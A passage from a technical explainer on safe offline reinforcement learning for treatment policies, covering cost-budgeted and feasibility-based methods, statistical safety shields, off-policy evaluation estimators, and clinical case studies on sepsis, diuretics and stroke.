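FISOR is safe in tests but often earns little reward, and it treats any cost at all as a violation. A hospital might accept a few hours of low pressure. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, therefore make the remaining cost budget $\delta$ part of the state. Their method, BCRL, first learns $Q_C(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after an action. It permits the action if $Q_C(s,a)\le\delta$, and then updates the budget:

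$$\delta'=V_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. Take a patient with a budget of 3 hours and a dose with $Q_C=2$, and ignore discounting. The dose works half the time, after which no more danger is necessary, and fails half the time, after which at least 4 more hours are expected. The spare hour carries over, so the budget becomes 1 if the dose works and 5 if it fails. The average is still 3, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost stays within the original limit if the cost values are exact. But an unlucky patient gets a larger allowance, which a hard limit would never permit.

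Policies trained with BCRL on records of real ships in the Singapore Strait succeeded in 88% of their attempts and had a close-encounter rate of 0.26, slightly below the human crews' 0.30. CCAC, a competing method trained on the same records, had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never succeeded.

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, return to the hard constraint and try to recover the lost reward. Suppose a policy could earn 100 points from some state by passing through danger, or 60 by avoiding it. A reward value learned separately from safety is 100, which is misleading. EpiFlow learns a function of the state and a reward target $z$:

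$$\hat V(s,z)=\max_\pi\ \min\{\text{total reward}-z,\ \text{smallest safety margin}\}$$

This is zero or more only if some policy can earn $z$ without ever entering an unsafe state. In the example, a search for the largest such $z$ gives 60. The policy then picks actions that keep $\hat V$ high at that target, while a flow model of the recorded behaviour keeps the policy near the data.

On eight tasks with simulated robots and vehicles, EpiFlow earned the most reward among the methods with no observed violations. It had a few violations on other tasks, which Tayal and colleagues attribute to sparse data near the edge of the safe region. They state that the method is not formally verified and assumes an action always has the same result in a given state. Handling random outcomes properly would require knowing the worst possible next state, but a record contains only the one that occurred.

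Engineers can also train a network on recorded transitions to act as a barrier function. Tayal and colleagues tested two such methods, NCBF and V-OCBF, and found them very safe but too cautious to earn much reward. Neither has the proof that makes an ordinary barrier trustworthy, because checking the barrier condition at recorded points does not establish it between them. A proof is possible if every state lies within a distance $r$ of a checked point, the condition changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and it holds with a margin of at least $Lr$ at every checked point. With ten values for each of 12 measurements, that requires checking a trillion points. The engineer also still needs a trusted bound on how the patient responds.

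Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's safety values but changes how the policy uses them. A network turns random inputs into plausible actions. When the state is close to infeasible, FOCAL draws the inputs from a narrower range, which gives more typical actions. It generates 16 candidates, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. On one walking task, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps, while FISOR took about 18. Keswani and colleagues note that the filtering reduces violations but cannot eliminate them, because the safety estimates come from limited data.

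### What the DSRL benchmark counts as safe

Most of these methods report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a set of 38 simulated tasks with robots, drones and cars. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within a limit. Keswani and colleagues set the limit at 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for the other two, and averaged results over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a policy with no unsafe steps in 19 episodes and 150 in the twentieth has an average cost of 7.5, so it counts as safe.

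Many methods fail even this lenient test. These are the results on the 26 tasks that Keswani and colleagues used.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Ignores it | 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | BCQ with a Lagrangian price | 25 |
| COptiDICE | Limits the cost of the states and actions the policy would visit | 24 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a target reward and cost | 16 |
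| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 14 |
| LSPC | Weighted cloning within a learned set of safe actions | 11 |
| FISOR | Learns feasible states | 0 |
| FOCAL | Learns feasible states | 0 |

FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR on two of the three groups of tasks and about the same on the third. BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 28 tasks in its paper's main table, but its results varied widely between tests. On the PointButton1 task, its average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a spread of ±2.10. Costs can't be negative, so some tests must have gone far over the limit.

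Selecting and relabelling the training data also helps. Few recorded trajectories have a cost close to the limit, so CDT has few examples of the behaviour it needs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) deletes every trajectory over the limit and relabels the rest as if each had started with the full budget. The model then learns from all the safe trajectories, and it met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks.

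### When the records contain no accidents

Methods that learn which states are feasible need examples of unsafe ones, and careful operators produce very few. If a supervisor stops a robot just before every collision, the last recorded state looks safe, although the robot would have crashed a moment later. FISOR's network then never receives a positive score, so nothing in its training leads it to classify any state as infeasible.

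*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested offline methods on 17 DSRL tasks after deleting all the unsafe data. FISOR, normally the safest of the older methods, exceeded the cost limit on all 17, with an average cost 10.7 times the limit. Behaviour cloning also exceeded it on all 17, although every example it copied was safe.

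Their method, PROCO, replaces the missing accidents with a written rule and a learned model:

1. A large language model turns the rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, so that it also marks states close to a violation.
2. The researchers test the program on 100 real unsafe examples, all of which it should catch, and on the safe records, of which it should flag only a moderate share. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
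3. Several networks learn from the records how the system moves.
4. Starting from recorded states, the policy acts for a few steps in this learned model, with random noise added to its actions. PROCO keeps only the simulated trajectories that break the rule.
5. FISOR, or a similar method, learns which states are feasible from the real and simulated data together, using the most dangerous of the networks' predictions. It learns reward from the real records only.

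The strictness in step 1 matters because the learned model gets less accurate with every simulated step. If the program also marks states near a violation, the simulation needs fewer steps to reach a marked state.

With PROCO, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost fell to 0.6 times the limit. Its average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the best recorded episode. PROCO helped two other methods less, raising LSPC from 2 safe tasks to 8 and CAPS from 1 to 12. Removing the learned model, the instruction to be strict, or the checks in step 2 made safety noticeably worse. PROCO also did worse with DeepSeek R1 as its language model than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

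The test was probably easier than a hospital would be. The method had 100 unsafe examples to learn from. Xue and colleagues also deleted the accidents from data collected by policies that often came close to having them, which left the networks plenty of examples of how a robot moves near an obstacle. Good doctors keep patients well away from danger, so their records would probably contain fewer such examples. A rule such as "pressure must not fall below 50" is easy to program, but the learned model would have to predict from little data which doses cause such a fall.

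### A shield built from counts

None of these methods gives a stated level of confidence that an action is safe. For systems with a limited number of states, Galesloot and colleagues provide one by building a shield from the records themselves.

They first count how often each action in each state led to each next state. This gives an estimated probability for every transition, and Hoeffding's inequality puts an interval around it. With $N$ records of the action, the true probability lies within

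$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the estimate, except with probability $\delta$. The paper allows a total error probability of 10% and divides it among all the transitions. A small model with 200 transitions therefore has $\delta=0.0005$ for each.

| Records of the action | Interval around the estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 |
| 4.1 million | ±0.001 |

Making an estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as much data. To detect one extra death per thousand patients, a hospital would need over four million records of the same dose given to the same kind of patient.

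The next step is to find the worst case. Some states are targets, such as "discharged alive", and some are unsafe. The *reach-avoid* probability is the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. Its worst-case value is 1 in a target, 0 in an unsafe state, and otherwise

$$Q(s,a)=\min_{T}\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

where the minimum covers all transition probabilities that fit the intervals. The shield allows an action if $Q(s,a)>1-\theta$, so that the worst-case risk is below the threshold $\theta$. If the intervals are correct, the true risk is below it too.

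Suppose a dose led to a crisis in 5 of 100 patients and to discharge in the rest. The estimated risk, taken from the raw frequency, is 5%, but the true risk could be as high as 25%, so a shield with $\theta=0.2$ blocks the dose. With 500 crises among 10,000 patients, the worst case is 7%, and the shield allows it. Even a dose that has never led to a crisis needs 104 records before the shield allows it, and more than 41,000 if $\theta=0.01$.

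The shield then restricts SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline wherever an action has too few records. In the earlier SPIBB example, the low, medium and high doses had 60, 30 and 2 records, and estimated values of 70, 74 and 95. With ten times as many records, all three doses would exceed SPIBB's threshold of 5, and SPIBB would give everyone the high dose based on 20 patients. The shield blocks the high dose because its interval is ±0.46. The doctors gave the high dose 10% of the time, and shielded SPIBB splits that 10% equally between the other two doses, if both pass the shield. The result is a *shielded baseline* of 65% low and 35% medium. SPIBB then improves on that baseline by giving everyone the medium dose.

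SPIBB's guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, not with the doctors' current practice. If the shield blocks a good treatment because that treatment is rare, the new policy can be worse than current practice without violating the guarantee.

### Results in four small worlds

Galesloot and colleagues tested this on four problems, with 1,000 runs of each. For every run, they collected a new dataset with a partly random baseline policy.

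- Random MDPs have 50 states, five of them traps, and randomly chosen transition probabilities.
- In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, and a large penalty if it goes over.
- In Frozen Lake, a walker crosses a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes in it.
- In a simplified Pacman, the player has to cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts. It has 117,649 states.

With small datasets, adding the shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI (which lowers the value of actions with uncertain results) improved average performance. The gains were generally larger in the average of the worst 1% of runs, which was ten runs. In Pacman, the shielded versions' average over their worst 1% of runs was higher than the unshielded versions' average over all runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

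The safety result is less direct, because Galesloot and colleagues inferred it from the scores. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative score proves that a policy sometimes enters one, but a policy that does so can still have a positive score. In Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

When no action meets the threshold, the method allows the action that comes closest and any that are nearly as good, but the guarantee no longer applies. The Pacman shield used a threshold of 1%. Meeting it takes tens of thousands of records for any action that might lead to a ghost, so the shield probably relied on this fallback often. If so, the Pacman result is good evidence for ranking actions by their worst-case risk, but little evidence about the guarantee.

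The guarantee also requires knowing, from outside the data, which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. A hospital can list the unsafe states but would struggle to list every transition that can't happen. It can't establish from its records that a transition is impossible, because an outcome with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 records. The intervals also account only for chance variation, not for confounding.

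### Limiting the total risk

The shield applies the threshold $\theta$ to each decision separately, and calculates the risk as if the policy will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose an action has a 5% risk of disaster and otherwise returns the patient to the same state, where a risk-free action is available. With $\theta=0.2$, the shield allows the risky action every time, because its calculation doesn't include the risks already taken. After 20 repetitions, the chance of at least one disaster is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

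*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a *violation budget* that limits the total risk from the start. After each action, the shield assigns a budget to every possible next state. A disaster uses a budget of 1, and the worst-case average of the new budgets can't exceed the current one. With a total limit of 20%, the first action with a 5% risk leaves a budget of $(0.20-0.05)/0.95$, or 15.8%, if nothing goes wrong. The next three leave 11.4%, 6.7% and 1.8%. The shield then blocks a fifth, because five such actions would carry a total risk of 23%.

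The tests also showed why the intervals are necessary. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields with intervals stayed within the limit but earned less reward. For some tasks, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield with intervals. The tests were short, with 15 episodes per measurement and three training runs.

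These shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, all drawn from a simulator. In hospital records, many doses have no examples. The interval for such a dose runs from almost 0 to 1, so the shield has to treat any disaster the dose could cause as certain.

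## Estimating a policy's value before it acts

Although a shield can block some dangerous doses, the hospital still has to know whether patients would do better under the new policy. A developer can test a game-playing program by letting it play, but a hospital that forbids trials has to estimate the policy's value from records of what its doctors did. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. The estimate replaces a trial, so nothing will correct an error in it before the hospital treats its first patient under the policy.

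Ordinary held-out data are not enough to evaluate a treatment policy. Researchers can test a program that reads X-rays on new images because each image is labeled with the correct answer. A held-out patient record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor chose, so if the policy would have chosen another dose, the record doesn't contain the result.

### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* extends the reweighting from the example of the 200 patients to a whole course of treatment. Patient $i$'s weight is the product of the ratios for all $T$ decisions, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the doctors' policy:

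$$\rho_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)},\qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i\,G_i$$

Here $G_i$ is the patient's total discounted reward. The estimate is right on average if the doctors sometimes give each dose the new policy might give, the analyst knows the doctors' probabilities, and the state includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome.

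Any single estimate can still be absurd. Suppose four patients have weights of 0, 0, 2 and 6, and only the first and last survive. The formula gives a survival rate of 6/4, or 150%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}$$

This gives 6/8, or 75%. The weighted version is slightly biased, but it is usually much steadier, and the bias disappears as records accumulate.

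In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the doctors' probabilities. If doctors chose a treatment 2% of the time and the model estimates 1%, the weight given to that patient doubles. In *Position*, a critique of research on learned treatment policies, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that the model's errors tended to be largest for these small probabilities. Calibration, a standard way to correct a model's probabilities, made the largest weights even larger.

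### How quickly the usable records run out

Suppose the new policy always picks one dose in each state, and the doctors pick the same dose 80% of the time. A record with 20 decisions gets a weight above zero only if all 20 match, which happens in $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of records. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about 115 it could use. If 80% of those patients survived, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points either way, too wide to detect an improvement of 2 points. With 50% agreement, about one record in a million is usable, as in the earlier example of doctors who chose by coin toss.

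The remaining records rarely have equal weights, which reduces the information further. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\rho_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}$$

A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 3.9. A common rule of thumb is to distrust importance sampling when the effective sample size is below 10% of the number of records. But a high value proves little by itself, because confounding doesn't lower it and a policy that copies the doctors always has an effective sample size of 100% of the records.

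*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common remedy, evaluating a slightly randomised version of the policy that takes the preferred action 99% of the time. Records that don't match the policy's preferred actions then keep a small weight, but the estimate is for the randomised version rather than the real policy. Over 20 decisions, the randomised version departs from the real one at least once for 18% of patients.

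For an acceptance test, a hospital needs a *high-confidence lower bound*. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $\rho_iG_i$ always lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J_{\text{IS}}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the 80% example, let the reward be 1 for survival and suppose the doctors give each matching dose with probability 0.8. Each matching record then has a weight of 87, so $b=87$. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts 1.06 from a survival rate that can't exceed 1. Reducing the subtracted amount to 0.02 would take about 28 million records. When only a few weights are extreme, clipping them gives a tighter bound. The bound remains valid if rewards are never negative, because clipping can then only lower the estimate.

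### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

*Fitted Q-evaluation* learns the new policy's Q-values from the records. It starts from zero and repeatedly fits a model to

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

The estimate is the average value of the policy's actions in the patients' first states:

$$\hat J_{\text{FQE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a|s_1^i)\,Q(s_1^i,a)$$

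The update doesn't take a maximum over doses, so it doesn't favor overestimated ones as Q-learning does. It can also learn from every row, including those of patients whose treatment later differed from the policy's. The method requires data on the doses the policy would choose and a model flexible enough to represent the true Q-values. Where those data are missing, the model extrapolates, and the method has no built-in warning comparable to a low effective sample size.

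Some studies skip this step and report the Q-values that the learning algorithm produced during training. These *direct Q estimates* tend to be too high, because the algorithm chose the policy by maximising them.

*Doubly robust* estimators use importance weights to correct a model's Q-values. Working back from the last decision, they calculate

$$\hat V_t=\sum_a\pi(a|s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

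where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for that one decision. The bracket is the amount by which the patient did better than predicted. Suppose the policy always gives a certain dose, the doctors give it half the time, and the model predicts 70 points for it. A patient who got that dose and scored 90 contributes 70 + 2 × 20 = 110. A patient who got another dose contributes 70.

The corrections average zero if the Q-values are right, and they cancel the model's errors if the doctors' probabilities are right. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right. With hospital data both are usually somewhat wrong, and a large, wrong weight can magnify the model's error.

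### Policies that should score badly

One way to test an estimator is to apply it to policies that no doctor would use. Luo and colleagues did this with sepsis records from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database mentioned earlier. They compared ten policies, including random treatment, no drugs and maximum doses for everyone, in 17,550 evaluations covering nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and repeated runs.

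With a reward based on a hospital warning score, the doctors' actual average was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gave random treatment a better score, −3.84. A deep Q-network scored −3.79 and would have looked like a success if nobody had tested random treatment. The doubly robust estimate for giving every patient the maximum dose was −0.19, apparently far better than the doctors. With one of the other rewards, the learned policies generally did beat the naive ones, so the failure depends on the set-up. But when an estimator ranks random treatment above doctors, its ranking of a learned policy is not evidence of that policy's quality.

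Missing data can produce the same result. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulated ward built from MIMIC-III, estimates what an action does in a given state only if there are more than 20 records of it. For any other action, it uses the average effect of the well-recorded ones. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, compared this assumption with the worst case, in which every rarely recorded action leads to death. They propose reporting a range of survival rates for each policy.

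| Policy | Worst case | Upper limit if rare actions are no better than usual ones | Upper limit with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, well-recorded actions only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, any action | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the benchmark's usual assumption, random treatment is about as good as the doctors. The doctors' range is wide because they take at least one rarely recorded action for 48% of patients.

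This method ranks one policy above another only if the bottom of its value range is higher than the top of the other's. Among pairs in which at least one policy takes rarely recorded actions, the method can rank 46.3% with the assumption and 6.6% without it. In a simulator where the true values were known and the data for well-recorded actions were exact, none of 152,237 such rankings was wrong. When Alif and colleagues estimated those data from records instead, about one ranking in ten was wrong because the ranges don't allow for sampling error.

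Newer estimators may help in particular situations, such as when the records hide some actions. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) presents an estimator for this case. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, it estimated an organ-failure score of 62.10 for always giving intravenous fluids and 68.63 for never giving them, where lower is better. An existing method estimated 66.29 and 67.15, with overlapping confidence intervals. The new estimator separates the two policies clearly, but the records contain no true policy values to check its estimates against.

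*EHR-MPC* (2026) recommends comparing the estimate from importance sampling with the estimate from simulated treatment in a learned patient model, because agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. But both methods use the same records, so an unrecorded factor could bias both estimates in the same direction.

### Choosing settings without trials

Offline algorithms have settings such as network size, training time and degree of pessimism. A team that can't try the resulting policies has to choose among them by estimated value. Tang and Wiens tested how well this works on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 candidates with different settings and measured the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

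| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation in a learned patient model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of its parts, and the policy it ranked first was sometimes far from the best. But for every method in the table except the last, the five top-ranked policies usually included one nearly as good as the best.

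Fitted Q-evaluation takes a lot of computation because it trains new models for each candidate policy, whereas importance sampling uses one model of the doctors' decisions for all of them. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to choose a shortlist and fitted Q-evaluation to rank it. With a shortlist of 24, this did at least as well as fitted Q-evaluation on all 96 candidates, except when there were very few validation records.

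These conditions were favourable because the data came from 10,000 simulated patients treated at random, so every treatment was well covered and no hidden factor influenced the choice of treatment. The correlations would probably be lower in a hospital.

Picking the policy with the highest estimate causes the same kind of overestimate as picking the highest Q-value. If all 96 candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 5 points too high on average. Real candidates resemble each other, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it. The final estimate therefore needs a separate set of patients, as in an acceptance test.

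Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, built these precautions into a procedure called PROP-RL. Their policy decides each day whether hospital patients who needed oxygen should get a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The procedure works as follows:

1. Reserve the 6,805 hospital stays from 2019 for the final test.
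2. Split the 29,765 earlier stays into training and validation sets in ten different random ways.
3. Choose the settings that do best across all ten splits according to weighted importance sampling, and reject policies whose effective sample size is below 10% of the validation set. The settings include how to group patients into states.
4. Retrain on all the earlier stays, and leave the decision to the doctors in states where the choice makes little difference.
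5. Estimate the policy's value on the 2019 stays.

The final policy used 60 states. It left the decision to the doctors in 36, recommended their majority choice in 22 and went against it in two. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with an effective sample size of 3,168, which is high largely because the policy rarely disagrees with the doctors. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that involved one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550.

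The results depended on these precautions. With one split and one way of grouping patients, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5% on the 2019 patients, higher than the doctors'. Without step 4, in which the policy defers to the doctors, no policy reached the 10% cutoff. Lee and colleagues still consider the result preliminary to a study on new patients, partly because unrecorded factors may remain.

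### A gain that came from the reward

Even a careful estimate can be wrong if the reward measures how ill patients were to begin with. Rhee examined this problem in the stroke registry mentioned earlier, using 44,894 patients admitted to Korean hospitals since 2018. Each patient's treatment involved two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six combinations of blood thinners and statins to choose from. The main reward was the patient's disability score after three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), divided by 6 and with the sign reversed.

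Rhee first compared five families of algorithms on the same reward: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past states and rewards. None showed an improvement over the doctors. But when Rhee tested 14 reward designs, some appeared to produce a gain. Adding a penalty for early deterioration gave CQL an estimated gain of +0.0101 ($p=0.0002$).

To remove baseline severity, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 baseline variables that excluded treatment. The new reward counted only the difference from that prediction:

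$$r=-\frac{\text{actual disability}-\text{predicted disability}}{6}$$

A patient whose final score matches the predicted score now gets a reward of 0, whether that score is 4 or 1. Under the original reward, the patient who ended at 1 got 0.5 more than the one who ended at 4, although neither did better than expected. Rhee corrected the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

| Reward | Severity removed from | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
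|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | Nothing | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Disability at 3 months | Disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| With early deterioration | Nothing | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| With early deterioration | Disability only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With early deterioration | Both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Disability at 1 year | Nothing | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
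| Disability at 1 year | Disability | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

With both parts corrected, the gain was +0.0025 and no longer statistically significant ($p=0.291$). The one-year results, from 35,744 of the patients, followed the same pattern.

An exact evaluation would not have changed, because the predicted outcome doesn't depend on the policy and subtracting it shifts every policy's true value by the same amount. The drop therefore suggests that the Q-values included differences due to severity as if they were effects of treatment. One possible reason is that the state held only 421 features, fewer than the prediction model used. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*.

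Other estimators did not help. The policy recommended an anticoagulant alone much more often than the doctors did, and only 2.5% of patients had received that treatment. One patient's importance weight reached $9.8\times10^{14}$. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even with only two decisions per patient. Across about 450 training runs, direct Q estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

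The usual sensitivity check did not detect the problem either. An *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The +0.0101 gain had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that no plausible hidden factor could account for it. But the check covers only unrecorded factors, and severity was recorded and distorted the estimate through the reward.

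The figure of 18.37 is also doubtful. E-values apply to risk ratios, and Rhee converted the gain into a risk ratio with a non-standard formula based on the gain divided by its standard error. A smaller standard error therefore raises the E-value even if the gain stays the same. Rhee's alternative assumptions about the standard error gave E-values of up to 302.

Rhee describes the corrected reward as a stress test and warns that the correction may remove up to 27% of a real benefit. Allowing for this would raise the +0.0033 in the table only to about +0.0045. Even the original +0.0101 is 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, and Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The study could have missed gains smaller than about 0.006.

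The finding also comes from a single registry of specialist hospitals that already follow guidelines closely. Over 98% of the features were practically the same at both decisions, so a sequential method had little to improve. The tests of confounding used only CQL. In a separate analysis without reinforcement learning, the correction removed 75–90% of an apparent benefit from statins, leaving a small benefit.

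Correcting the reward for baseline severity would not fix every form of confounding. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care rather than because the patient has improved. The records have no label distinguishing the two reasons, and the usual measure of prediction error doesn't reveal the problem.

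### Checks for a published claim

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist, which still needs testing on other data. Rhee also notes that three widely cited clinical papers did not report fitted Q-evaluation. The list below combines several of the checklist's steps with the other precautions. A claim that passes these checks is a reason to plan a prospective study.

1. **Test patients.** The final estimate should come from patients whom the team did not use for training or for choosing settings, preferably from a later period.
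2. **Estimator.** Disregard direct Q estimates reported alone. Rhee's rule is not to rely on them if they are at least twice the fitted Q-evaluation estimate.
3. **Effective sample size.** Look for it both overall and among the patients for whom the policy departs from the doctors. Below 10% of the records, importance sampling is weak evidence.
4. **Naive policies.** The same estimator should rank random treatment and fixed doses below the doctors.
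5. **Rare treatments.** Check how often the policy chooses treatments with few records, and whether the gain remains if those treatments work badly.
6. **Reward.** Check whether the gain remains after subtracting the outcome predicted from the patient's condition before treatment.
7. **Missing reasons.** Ask doctors what influenced their choices but never reached the records, such as a decision to give only comfort care.
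8. **Time order.** Check that the rows keep events in their real order, because binned data can mislead the evaluation as well as the training.
9. **Size of the gain.** Convert it into deaths or disability, and check whether the interval includes zero.

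## Combining the methods and putting the policy into use

After a policy passes these checks, a hospital can make its first use on a patient safer by combining methods. The hospital can train a starting policy to imitate its doctors, improve that policy with offline reinforcement learning, and apply a run-time constraint to the improved policy's commands before they reach the pump.

| | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning | Run-time constraints |
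|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Records of competent people at work | The same, plus rewards, varied actions and no hidden factors | A rule, a correct safety model and reliable sensors |
| Can guarantee | Average results close to those people's, given enough records | Results close to the best policy the data cover, or no worse than the baseline by more than a margin | That the system never breaks the rule while the model holds |
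| Cannot do | Correct mistakes that the experts share | Judge actions that nobody tried | Choose well among permitted actions |
| How failure shows | Good accuracy on records, then drift into unfamiliar states | Real results far below the estimate | Constant interventions and unfinished tasks, or an accident without warning if the model is wrong |

### One dosing decision, three methods

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of a single decision. The patients were all in the same state, and nothing unrecorded influenced the choice of dose.

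| Dose | Records | Success | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,500 | 84% | 12 (0.48%) |
| Standard | 7,000 | 80% | 70 (1%) |
| High | 500 | 90% | 20 (4%) |

A clone gives the doses in the same proportions as the doctors. Its success rate is 0.25 × 84 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.05 × 90 = 81.5%, and it harms 1.02% of patients, the same share as the doctors.

Offline learning with success as the only reward gives everyone the high dose, which raises success to 90% but also raises harm to 4%. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because 500 records are enough to show that the high dose succeeds more often. The mistake is in the reward, which leaves out harm. The low dose would score higher if each harm cancelled out more than 1.7 successes, since the high dose adds 6 percentage points of success and 3.52 points of harm.

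A limit of 1% harm on each dose rules out the high dose. The low dose has a higher success rate and a lower risk of harm than the standard one, so the policy gives it to everyone, with 84% success and 0.48% harm. If the limit applied only to average harm across patients, the best policy would give the high dose to about 15% of patients, picked at random. Overall success would be 84.9%, but the patients given the high dose would face a 4% risk of harm.

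A run-time constraint that blocks the high dose, which is the most dangerous, leaves the clone to choose between the other two. Success is then 81.1% and harm is 0.86%. The improvement to 84% comes from offline learning, not from the constraint.

The 0.48% is only an estimate, so the hospital needs an upper bound on the true rate before it can certify the limit. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

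$$\frac{12}{2500}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 2500}}=0.0048+0.0245\approx 2.9\%$$

which is far above 1%. The hospital would need about 55,000 records of the low dose to certify the limit this way. An exact binomial bound is tighter because it uses the fact that each patient either comes to harm or doesn't. It is the rate $p$ at which 12 or fewer harms would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{2500}{k}p^k(1-p)^{2500-k}=0.05$$

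The solution is about 0.8%, so the low dose passes. If the hospital divides the 5% among the three doses to account for testing all of them, the figure rises to about 0.9% and the low dose still passes. The standard dose, which is the hospital's usual treatment, has a bound of 1.2%, so the hospital can't certify it.

### What a filter does to the policy behind it

Over a course of treatment, a filter also changes which states the policy meets later. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. The policies were cloned from human demonstrations that went straight to the goal. Without a filter, every run hit the obstacle, though one model still finished the two tasks 30% and 45% of the time. A barrier filter prevented every collision, but the same model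 then finished each task only once in 20 runs (5%), because the filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't include. A second model's success rate rose from 35% to 40% on one task and fell from 70% to 40% on the other.

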